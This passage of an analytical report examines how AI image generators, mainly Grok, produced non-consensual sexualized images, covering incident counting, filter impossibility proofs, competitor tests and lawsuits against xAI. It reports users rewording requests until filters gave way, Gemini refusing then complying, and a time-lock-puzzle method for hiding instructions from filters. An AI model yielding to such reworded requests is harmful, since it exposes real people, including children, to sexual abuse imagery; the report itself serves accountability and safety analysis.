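MIT's team also found that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, could match the experts' agreement on every scheme after the team revised the model's instructions, though the experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31. The team made the revisions using the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones.

### What press reports do to the counts

Both databases depend on news coverage, and their totals can change for reasons unrelated to the safety of the products. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three factors that a raw count mixes together:

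reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as the number of images generated. Suppose a generator's exposure doubles, better filters halve the harm rate, and the share of harms that reach the press triples. The number of reported incidents then triples (2 × 0.5 × 3), although the product is safer and the actual number of harms hasn't changed.

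Incident counts depend just as much on what a database treats as one incident. The OECD's monitor created at least eleven entries about Grok's sexualized images between January 2 and February 10, 2026. It recorded *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers Global Backlash* (2026) on January 7 and *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026) a day later. Some of the eleven cover new developments, such as a British investigation, but the entries are mostly new stories about the same images. The AI Incident Database put 29 reports under its main entry. The New York Times estimated that there were at least 1.8 million images. A chart of monthly incidents could show this episode as one event or eleven, and neither number measures how many people were harmed.

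Mengesha and colleagues found the same problem with incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase must come from a few entries about large groups of users, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. The other 2025 entries describe six individual cases and three safety tests.

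News coverage also favors sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm. @Grok's public replies led to hundreds of stories, while a fake nude that a boy makes in a private app and shows to a few classmates will probably lead to none. Cases where a filter wrongly blocks a harmless request are even less likely to be covered, since few reporters will write about a nurse who was refused a drawing for a clinic leaflet.

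Official reports could eventually fill some of these gaps. As of May 2026, only the EU and California had rules requiring companies to report AI incidents, and New York's rules take effect in 2027. California's and New York's rules cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a few developers. None of the three jurisdictions requires the authorities to publish the reports.

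## The case for treating failures as limits of the technology

Outsiders seldom learn why a filter let an image through, so a provider can often blame the technology. The argument is that any generator people find useful will produce some prohibited images however careful the company is, and that a missed image is no more proof of negligence than a spam message in an inbox. xAI made a crude version of this argument when it talked about "adversarial users". A better version is worth considering because most of its premises are true.

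### The argument at its strongest

Whether an image is harmful often depends on facts that appear in neither the request nor the picture. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, identified 1,526 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which @Grok made a sexualized image on request. Even with the text and usually the pictures, they could not establish whether the person shown had consented. In 57 cases the user wrote as if the photo showed the user, which may not have been true. When the three researchers separately labeled the same 200 conversations, they agreed well but not fully (a kappa of about 0.73). They differed over whether a picture showed a real person and whether it was intimate, judgments that a filter has to make within seconds.

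Even when the violation is visible, setting a filter's threshold to catch more violations also makes it wrongly block more acceptable content. Users also adapt. After X banned bikini edits in January, about 3 percent of the image conversations that Fontana and colleagues analyzed still produced sexualized images. Only 5 percent of those cases involved a request for swimwear, while more than half involved some kind of sexualized outfit. Some users had probably moved on to requests that the new block didn't cover, though the study has no data from before the ban for comparison.

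Finally, if courts and regulators treated each missed case as the provider's fault, a company's safest course would be to refuse almost any picture of a person. The nurse would not get her leaflet, and the most determined abusers would switch to open-weight models, which people can run without filters or monitoring.

### Filters on models that anyone can run

The filters of a hosted generator such as ChatGPT run on the company's servers, where users can't disable them. An open-weight model may come with a separate filter, as Stable Diffusion does, but the person running the software decides whether to use it. Learned refusals and the effects of filtering the training data are part of the model itself, so they are harder to remove, but further training can undo them.

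Such training now takes few resources. *From Celebrities to Anyone* reports that as few as 20 photographs are enough to adapt a model to a specific person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that the number of models for imitating real people jumped in August 2024, when the open model Flux came out. On the model-sharing site Civitai, 80 percent of those tagged "Celebrity" were LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change a large model's output and take little computing power to train. The paper suggests that platforms require watermarks but says this would probably have limited effect, because people can train models on their own computers.

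Developers and platforms can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. After Civitai banned deepfakes of real people, about 5,000 of the models used to make them reappeared on Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*.

This premise is the most solid, but it covers only some of the failures. It explains pictures that people make on their own machines, but @Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini run on servers that their companies control. The limit also exists only because the developer chose to release the files. A company that hosts open models can still filter what passes through its site. Vaswani (2026) points out in *Most Hugging Face Image Editors Can Create Deepfake Nudes, Report Finds* that Hugging Face's policies forbid non-consensual sexual imagery, yet most of the editing models that AI Forensics tested there undressed a woman on request.

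### What the impossibility proofs establish

Computer scientists have proved that certain perfect filters cannot exist. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) offers two such proofs for text. The first applies Rice's theorem, a classic result that no general method can determine from a program's text how it will behave. Chatbots write programs, so the theorem matters for a filter meant to block every program that deletes a user's files and pass all others. A program might run a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation ends, and no method can determine for every calculation whether it ends. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

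Their second proof therefore covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible rule, and that the filter cannot determine which rules the recipient can reverse. It also counts two texts as equally forbidden if the recipient can turn one into the other. Any text might then be a forbidden one in another form, so a consistent filter has to block everything or nothing. The conclusion follows, but it depends heavily on counting such texts as equally forbidden. The proof also has little bearing on @Grok's public replies, because everyone in the thread could see the picture as posted, and an output classifier could have examined the same picture.

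Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. A harmful instruction can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. A second theorem covers output filters, including some that run longer than the model. For that proof, Ball and colleagues constructed both the model and the standard of harm.

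Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their first proof may behave in a contrived way, but they respond that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when attackers stole more than $60 million from contracts on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. This is a fair warning about future systems, but they also note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A classifier can fairly easily recognize that an edit has stripped someone to her underwear, even if it can't determine whether she agreed.

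The main conclusion drawn from the theorems is that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This is a poor defense for most providers, because the theorems concern filters built by someone who can query the model but can't see inside it. Providers such as xAI and OpenAI own their models and can retrain them.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) showed when a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. For a model that can produce every possible text, such a filter exists if and only if some procedure can always decide which texts are forbidden. No procedure can do that for a ban on all false statements of arithmetic, for example, so every filter for that rule makes infinitely many errors.

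This result does not apply to image generators with a fixed picture size. They have finitely many possible outputs, and Amer and colleagues show that a perfect filter exists in principle for a finite set. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, has 2^25,165,824 possible versions. A complete list of the forbidden versions would be a perfect filter, but nobody could write it down.

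Consent doesn't fit the framework of Amer and colleagues. They treat a rule as a fixed set of forbidden outputs, but whether a picture of a neighbor is forbidden depends on whether she consented, which no amount of computation can determine from the image. This is a real limit, although more information could ease it. OpenAI already lets adults confirm their age with a selfie, and a provider could similarly check that the user is the person in the photo, though this would take some effort and reduce privacy.

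### Infinitely many errors and a low error rate

Amer and colleagues show that a filter can make infinitely many errors and still fail very rarely. For any small number δ, some finite list of outputs accounts for more than 1 − δ of the model's output probability. A filter that passes the permitted outputs on this list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one with a probability below δ. If δ is 0.001, that is less than one output in 1,000. The filter still makes infinitely many errors, but nearly all of them are on texts the model will almost never write. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter exists but do not give a practical way to build one.

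A low average is not enough protection, because abusers don't choose their requests at random. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound for that case:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of requests that come from abusers, σ is the chance that an abuser gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss that such an output causes. Suppose abusers make one request in 1,000 and succeed 5 percent of the time. Then one request in 20,000 produces a forbidden output, or 50 a day for a generator with a million daily requests. If the provider reduces σ to 1 percent, the number falls to 10 a day. The impossibility proofs don't determine σ for any real product. Someone has to measure it, because it depends largely on the provider's filters.

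*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves that, for every prompt, a model with its filter is on average at least as safe as the same model without it. The filter rejects any next word fragment that would push the expected safety of the finished text below a set floor. The guarantee requires the exact expected safety at each step, which a developer can only estimate.

Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone who writes a rule for a filter also state how many errors are tolerable, in what kind of use and against what kind of adversary. They consider it a moral failure to use the impossibility of perfection as an excuse to avoid responsibility.

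### The same requests to different products

If a failure comes from the limits of the technology, competitors with similar technology should fail at similar rates. Reuters' January 2026 test is the best check of this so far. Across two rounds, Grok fulfilled 74 of 98 requests for sexualized edits of people who the reporters said had not consented. It returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of the other 24 cases, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In some of the rest, it gave no answer, showed an error message, or produced a picture of somebody else.

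Reuters ran identical or nearly identical prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. The article doesn't give the number of prompts per system. If it was 20, a system that complies with up to about 14 percent of such requests could still have refused them all by chance, but that rate is far below Grok's 76 percent.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. WIRED had obtained bikini edits from both Gemini and ChatGPT a month earlier, and Gemini's results were mixed when WIRED later tested prompts from Grok's site (IBTimes UK). In October 2026, tests reported by Ars Technica still found failures in OpenAI's and Google's image models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

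The Guardian's hijab test produced different kinds of failure from the same picture. Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, on the grounds that it could not remove clothing or head coverings without consent, but complied after the request was reworded (SmarterArticles). Google therefore seems to have had a rule that its system failed to enforce, while ChatGPT and Grok apparently had no such rule. Claude doesn't edit images, and its response stated that it wouldn't make the edit anyway.

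Some differences between products come from policy. Columbia University's Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. As Columbia Journalism Review reports, Grok would show anyone, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures, and OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restricted. OpenAI made both ChatGPT and Sora, so it presumably could have made ChatGPT stricter.

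| Test | Request | Grok | OpenAI | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, January 2026 | Sexualized edits of clothed reporters | Fulfilled 74 of 98 | Refused all | Refused all | Llama refused all |
| WIRED, June 2026 | Prompts found on Grok's site | Source of the images | Blocked | Refused one, fulfilled one | Meta AI and Claude blocked |
| The Guardian, October 2026 | Remove a hijab | Complied | Complied | Refused, then complied | Claude refused |
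| Tow Center | Public figures at a protest | Allowed all | ChatGPT about half, Sora highly restricted | – | – |

Repeated tests can also show whether products improve. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. The center's earlier study had found that the companies' chatbots rejected false claims about elections, but their image generators then produced fake evidence for those claims (AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*). One company's progress suggests that the others could have improved too, unless they had decided to allow such pictures.

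None of these tests measured how many harmless requests the stricter products refused. ChatGPT and Gemini were popular image editors in January 2026, so they can't have been refusing everything.

### Grok before and after its restrictions

Comparing Grok's images over time avoids differences between companies. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent within about two weeks.

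The improvement was not due to the filters alone. Restricting access to paying subscribers changed who could make requests, and subscribers may have wanted different pictures. Some people had probably also lost interest. Still, a breakthrough in filtering is very unlikely to have happened in those two weeks, so xAI could probably have taken most of the same measures before it introduced photo editing on X.

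Grok's website and app stayed far more permissive than its account on X (AI Forensics), so xAI had evidently not applied the same safeguards everywhere. X also announced that it would block some pictures only where they were illegal. A company that uses a filter in one country can use it in another, however well it works, so leaving it off is a policy choice.

### Residual error and omitted safeguards

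A residual error is a case missed even after the provider has applied the safeguards reasonably available for that kind of content. An omitted safeguard is a rule or check that the provider could have used but left out, switched off or failed to connect. The distinction resembles the question in product liability law of whether a safer alternative design was available. AI Forensics accepts that providers can't eliminate all harmful output, but argues that outsiders can still judge the decision to adopt a safeguard and how well it works.

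The provider's records are the most direct evidence of whether a filter made a mistake or never ran. If the log for the neighbor's photo shows that the output classifier scored it 0.66 against a threshold of 0.70, the filter ran and made a mistake. If the log contains no score, the check never ran. The provider can still be at fault for a mistake, for example if it carelessly set the threshold too high, but then the dispute is about the threshold.

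Outsiders who lack the logs can test for a missing filter by repeating the request, since nearly all plain requests will succeed if there is no filter and only a small share will if the filter works. In Reuters' first round, a filter that caught 95 percent of the requests would have let through about three of the 55, and Grok fulfilled 45. OpenAI published a failure rate of about 1 in 170 for difficult sexual prompts, setting aside those that produced harmless pictures. That rate looks much more like the residual error of a working filter, although OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. Testers should also send the request through every entry point, since a failure that occurs only on the website suggests that someone left out a check there.

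Another test is to run an available classifier on the images that got through and count how many it would have blocked, including harmless ones. Fontana and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this test. They used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that processes text and pictures, to check 50,041 conversations in which @Grok had generated an image. It flagged 2,643, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them. As a blocking filter, it would have stopped the images in those 1,526 conversations but also wrongly blocked 1,117, or about 2.3 percent of the other conversations.

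The model would also have missed some requests. In the 200 hand-labeled conversations, it appears to have overlooked about one request among the 100 it hadn't flagged. At the same rate, it would have missed roughly 470 more across all 47,398 unflagged conversations. Running such a large model on every image would also be expensive, but a university group ran it on their own machines, and xAI has far more computing power.

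The 1,526 images came from 839 users, and the nine most active users produced a fifth of the images. If account monitoring had cut off each user after the first image, 839 images would have remained, 45 percent fewer. The real reduction would be smaller, because this estimate assumes that xAI would have detected each first image promptly and that nobody would have opened a new account.

A fair judgment of a failure must consider how often a safeguard would block harmless requests, because a provider should hardly have adopted one that stops abuse only by refusing a third of all ordinary edits. Outsiders can estimate the rate of wrongful blocks by sending harmless requests alongside prohibited ones, but only the provider can supply the filter scores, the thresholds and the dates on which it switched each check on. A company that says a failure was unavoidable is therefore in the best position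 to prove it.

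## Failures as product defects

In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over the filter scores, thresholds and dates that outsiders lack. Since January 2026, people whom Grok digitally undressed have sued xAI in several US courts, and the three main suits all argue that Grok is a defective product. No US court seems to have decided yet whether an image generator was defective.

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers usually add a negligence claim, which requires proof that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care.

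### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, such as a cracked brake hose on one car in ten thousand. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every car has it. A failure to warn is the lack of a warning or instruction that would have let people avoid a foreseeable danger.

Generators have few manufacturing defects in the usual sense, because every user gets the same software. But a product does depart from its design if the company planned a filter on the edit button and an engineer forgot to connect it. The "bug" that OpenAI blamed for ChatGPT's erotica might also be a manufacturing defect. Most of Grok's bikini edits fit less well, since xAI apparently had no rule against them. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which opened *Doe v. X.AI* on January 23, alleges a manufacturing defect in case the design claim fails,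 but doesn't identify any intended design from which Grok departed.

Failure to warn is a weak theory of liability for non-consensual images, because a warning helps only someone who can act on it. A woman whose neighbor uploads her beach photo to an image generator has probably never used it, and a warning on his screen does not help her. Even so, MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists a "marketing defect", another name for failure to warn, among the claims of Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer. The theory suits chatbots better, because some parents would have watched their children's use more closely if OpenAI had told them that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

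### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The test works well when everyday experience is enough to judge, as with a car seat that collapses in a parking lot.

The consumer expectations test works badly for most of Grok's edits. A man who asks for a bikini picture and gets one has received what he expected, and the woman in the picture isn't a consumer of the product. Her not being a consumer is less of a problem in California, where the state's highest court extended strict liability to bystanders in 1969. The test fits better when the generator adds nudity that nobody requested, as Grok did with its topless videos of Taylor Swift.

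Courts use the risk-utility test for more technical products. It compares the dangers of a design with its benefits, and in many states the injured person must also propose a reasonable alternative design. That means a safer version that the company could have built at the time, without making the product much more expensive or less useful. In simplified form, leaving out the alternative is a defect if:

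*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

*B* is the burden of the alternative design, including the acceptable requests it blocks. The probability of harm is *p*₀ with the actual design and *p*₁ with the alternative, and *L* is the loss if the harm occurs.

Suppose a generator makes a million edits, 1,000 of them harmful. A filter would stop 900 of the harmful edits and wrongly block 1 percent of the harmless ones, or 9,990. If we value the annoyance of each wrongful block at ten cents and the filter costs $2,000 to run, the total cost is $2,999, or about $3.33 per harmful edit stopped. The filter is worth adding if preventing one harmful image is worth more than that. Juries won't do this calculation, and nobody can put an exact price on a fake nude, but a filter can evidently be reasonable even if it blocks eleven harmless edits for every harmful one.

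States assign the burden of proof differently. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. South Carolina's highest court ruled in 2010 that a plaintiff must show a feasible alternative design. *Doe* relies on California law, with South Carolina's as a fallback, so which state's law applies could matter a good deal. For New York, Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* cites a 2014 ruling under which a product is defective if it is unreasonably dangerous for its intended use and its utility doesn't outweigh the danger of selling it.

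### The alternative design proposed in Doe v. X.AI

The first plaintiff in *Doe* posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X on January 2, 2026. The next day she found that @Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. According to the complaint, X at first refused to remove the picture, and it stayed up for three days. More than a hundred people viewed it, and she lost about five hours of unpaid work.

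The complaint proposes five safeguards that it calls industry standard, and two changes to how @Grok posts. The last column of the table compares each with the evidence on Grok and its competitors.

| Proposed safeguard | Allegation about xAI | How much it would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Did not use standard methods | Little, since ordinary beach photos are enough to teach a model what a bikini looks like |
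| Red teaming, in which outside experts attack the safeguards before release | Did not do it appropriately | A lot, if xAI had acted on the results, because plain requests worked |
| Prompt filter | Did not properly set one up on X | A lot, since many requests were blunt |
| System prompt | Told Grok it had no restrictions on adult sexual content beyond the stated policies | Some, though an instruction doesn't guarantee a refusal |
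| Output classifier | Had none, or an ineffective one | A lot, since undressing is visible in the result |
| No public posting of deepfakes | Let @Grok post them | A lot for public exposure, nothing for private edits |
| Deletion by Grok on request | Did not build it | Some, but only after people had seen the picture |

The complaint overstates its case when it claims that with such safeguards the images "would never have been created". It cites OpenAI and Google as examples of good practice, yet reporters got bikini edits from both companies' chatbots in December 2025. xAI also told Canada's privacy regulator that it ran classifiers on prompts and finished images. If that is true, the dispute is about how well the classifiers worked and what rules they enforced, which should be possible to settle from xAI's records.

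However, the risk-utility test doesn't require a perfect alternative, and the evidence against xAI on this point is strong. In the study of @Grok's conversations from February and March 2026, an open-weight model used as a filter would have stopped about three quarters of the sexualized images and wrongly blocked 2.3 percent of the others. In early January, at least 41 percent of @Grok's images were sexualized pictures of women. With the same error rates, the filter would have stopped about 31 of every 100 images and wrongly blocked one or two. Some of the 31 would have shown invented or consenting people. A court would also need figures for classifiers that existed in December 2025, but even a much less accurate one would pass the test easily.

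Grok's own improvement in January is the most obvious evidence that a safer design was possible. Federal courts don't admit later repairs as proof of a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. But they do allow them as evidence that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes this. xAI may therefore prefer to concede that it could have built the safeguards and contest other points.

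The kind of injury may be a bigger obstacle to strict liability than the design. Strict liability developed for physical injuries and damaged property, but the *Doe* plaintiff suffered distress, lost pay and damage to her reputation. A judge could accept that Grok was badly designed and still refuse to apply strict liability to emotional harm alone. This probably explains why the complaint includes so many other claims. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, counts eleven, including defamation, public nuisance and invasion of privacy. One claim, under a California law on the commercial use of a person's likeness, carries damages of at least $750, but the plaintiffs must show that xAI used their likenesses to advertise or sell Grok.

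### The minors' class action

On March 16, 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in federal court in California. According to FindLaw, their suit makes 13 claims and they seek to represent thousands of minors. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that xAI generated sexual images of real children through Grok and through apps from other companies that licensed its technology.

Two more plaintiffs joined in July. One is the Wyoming woman whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from a photo of her at age 11. She also alleges that xAI obstructed the police investigation. According to Lieff Cabraser, xAI's report to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material contained only the original photo and no IP address, and xAI did not answer investigators' repeated requests. This allegation concerns xAI's conduct after its filters failed, which a better classifier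 would not have changed.

In the amended suit, the Tennessee plaintiffs also name Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on its tools. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* explains that this claim is harder in one respect because Stability AI's models are open-weight, so the company has little control over how people use them. The plaintiffs also have to prove which model made a picture, even though an app's user may not know.

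In another respect the claim is unusually strong, because the proposed alternative design is a product that Stability AI released. The company filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, and users complained of censorship. WHYY cites research that found a later version produced a higher share of sexual content, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. The plaintiffs conclude that Stability AI gave up a working safeguard for profit. Stability AI could answer that the low popularity shows how much the filter reduced the model's usefulness, which a risk-utility test has to count, but that answer is unlikely to persuade a jury when the harm is sexual images of children.

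Besides defective design, the suit relies on negligence, public nuisance, a trafficking law and Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child sexual abuse crimes sue for damages. Under Masha's Law, a victim can claim a fixed $150,000 instead of proving a larger loss, so these plaintiffs may not need product liability to win substantial compensation.

A separate class action followed in August. The plaintiff alleges that Grok used pictures of her childhood abuse to generate new ones (Daily Journal, *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*, 2026). She also alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it produces (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If she can prove this, she will have a much better argument about training data than the one in *Doe*. She wants a court to order xAI to destroy all such material it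 generated.

### Ashley St. Clair's case

St. Clair sued xAI in New York on January 15, eight days before the *Doe* plaintiff. She alleges that Grok made sexual images of her as an adult and put her in a string bikini in a picture of her as a child. She also alleges that Grok promised to stop when she objected, and that many more images followed. Her objection helps show that xAI had notice, if a person at the company saw it, but the chatbot's promise isn't evidence that anyone changed its filters.

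The parties soon disputed where the case should be heard. xAI had the suit moved to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas for breaking X's terms of service, which require users to bring claims there. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, called this "jolting" and said that any court would recognize Grok as "a not reasonably safe product" (Newsday). The location may affect the outcome, because a Texas statute requires plaintiffs to prove that a safer alternative design existed.

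### What the judges have decided about xAI

The rulings for and against xAI have so far been procedural. In July, a California federal judge let the plaintiffs in *Doe* remain anonymous, finding their fears of retaliation reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September, he refused to pause the suit or transfer it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

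KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes the procedural arguments before that order, which have no bearing on whether Grok was safe. By then there were four plaintiffs, one of them a man. xAI wanted to wait for related criminal proceedings to finish. It also argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had accepted the Texas clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that didn't bind him to later changes. The article doesn't say that the fourth plaintiff uses X.

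St. Clair has done worse in court. In January a New York judge denied her request for an immediate order against xAI and asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026)). In July the court refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it, finding that she had not shown a "likelihood of success on the merits" of her petition against the transfer (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)). That doesn't mean the judge thought her claims about Grok would fail. In August xAI asked the Texas court to let its own suit against her proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

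### Section 230

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Baldocchi notes that courts have therefore usually limited deepfake claims to the individual offenders. But a service that is even partly responsible for creating content counts as a provider of that content and loses the protection for it.

When a user supplies a photo of a clothed woman and a few words, and the generator returns her nearly naked, the model has produced the harmful part of the image. A provider such as xAI can still argue that the user supplied the photo and the idea, and that the generator only applied an edit, as any photo software does. St. Clair argues that Grok's output is xAI's own creation, as The Verge reported. David Himelfarb, a Toronto lawyer quoted by ABA Journal, thinks the old defense of merely hosting users' content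 "is falling apart". His prediction is not a court ruling, and Miller (2026) treats the question as open in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*.

Product claims are a second way for plaintiffs to get around Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court let the suit continue because it concerned Snap's own design and didn't depend on anything a user had posted. That precedent binds the California court hearing *Doe*.

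*Doe* is more vulnerable to a Section 230 defense where the complaint faults xAI for not letting Grok delete its posts on request. The statute normally protects decisions about removing posts, so the plaintiffs will have to argue that Grok wrote these posts itself.

### Free speech and the Garcia ruling

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company raised a free-speech defense, arguing that courts have consistently dismissed product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that its users have a right to receive speech (AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*).

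In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she found that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that the First Amendment barred the suit. She was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She also allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks, rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* notes that claims against Google and Character.AI's two founders also survived.

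Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. She could have reached a different view on speech with more evidence. She also did not rule on Section 230, and her decision doesn't bind other judges. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech organization FIRE, supported an early appeal on whether the First Amendment protects AI output. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case is unlikely to resolve that question.

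For image generators, the strength of the free-speech defense depends on the picture. The Constitution gives little protection to sexual images of identifiable children. An edited picture of an adult in a bikini is a harder case because it is not obscene. The plaintiffs can reply that the picture is a false statement about a real woman, or that they are suing over a missing safeguard rather than a message. xAI could fairly respond that requiring a safeguard against certain pictures restricts those pictures. A court would then have to weigh the woman's privacy against what seems a slight interest in making sexualized edits of her.

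### Whether a generator is a product

American law traditionally defines a product as a tangible thing for sale, with exceptions for things that work in much the same way, such as electricity. A provider can argue that its generator is an online service, which would make it liable only for negligence. If a chatbot counts as a product, it falls under a well-developed body of law that some call "highly punitive", according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of George Mason University slides on these cases.

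In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled that a book's ideas are not a product, though its paper and binding are. Two people had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to choose which mushrooms to eat. Conway drew a similar distinction between the app and the conversations. Grok's pictures are hard to classify this way because the content is itself the injury. However, the missing filter and the automatic public posting are functions of the software and have little to do with ideas, so they are the plaintiffs' best examples of a product defect.

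No 2026 ruling seems to have settled whether a chatbot's safety failures are product defects. The suit by Adam Raine's parents treats the lack of effective safeguards in ChatGPT as a design defect (Anderson Kill). In February, a judge grouped it with other California suits and paused them all until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The joint proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*), but the name describes the claims and isn't a finding that ChatGPT is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* states that the court in *Raine* has not resolved duty, defect or causation, and that courts have adopted no general theory of defects in AI.

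In April, OpenAI also failed to halt a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after conversations with ChatGPT. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes an overlapping state suit over the same deaths. The federal court let the suit continue without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective.

### The user as the cause

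Providers also argue that the person who typed the request caused the harm. US courts generally accept that another person's act can relieve a manufacturer of responsibility, but they are much less likely to do so if the manufacturer could have foreseen that act. OpenAI makes this argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September it said that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

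xAI has a weaker version of the argument. The shooter committed his crime with a gun, away from the product, while Grok made the harmful pictures itself. xAI can hardly call the misuse unforeseeable either, because its own privacy assessment had mentioned sexual exploitation and X's staff had warned about such images.

In July 2026 xAI tried to shift the cost to a user by suing Terry Harwood in federal court in Texas for damages and a permanent ban. Harwood, a South Carolina man, faces criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he opened several accounts under false names and, when Grok refused his prompts, kept changing them until he got sexual images. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output.

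xAI also wants Harwood to cover its costs if his victims sue the company. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that this demand rests on an indemnification clause in the terms of service, in which the user promises to pay for claims that his conduct causes. The clause can't defeat a victim's claim, because she never agreed to it. If she wins against xAI, the company has to pay her and then try to recover the money from Harwood, who may have far less than a jury would award.

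The facts in the Harwood complaint support xAI better than the company's general statements about users do. If Grok repeatedly refused his requests and he kept trying, at least one filter existed and worked some of the time. But a provider that has logged repeated refusals of requests for sexual images of minors has good reason to close the account before the next attempt. The new accounts under false names make that harder, though not impossible. The case is also very different from the bikini edits on X, where strangers made blunt requests in public and @Grok complied.

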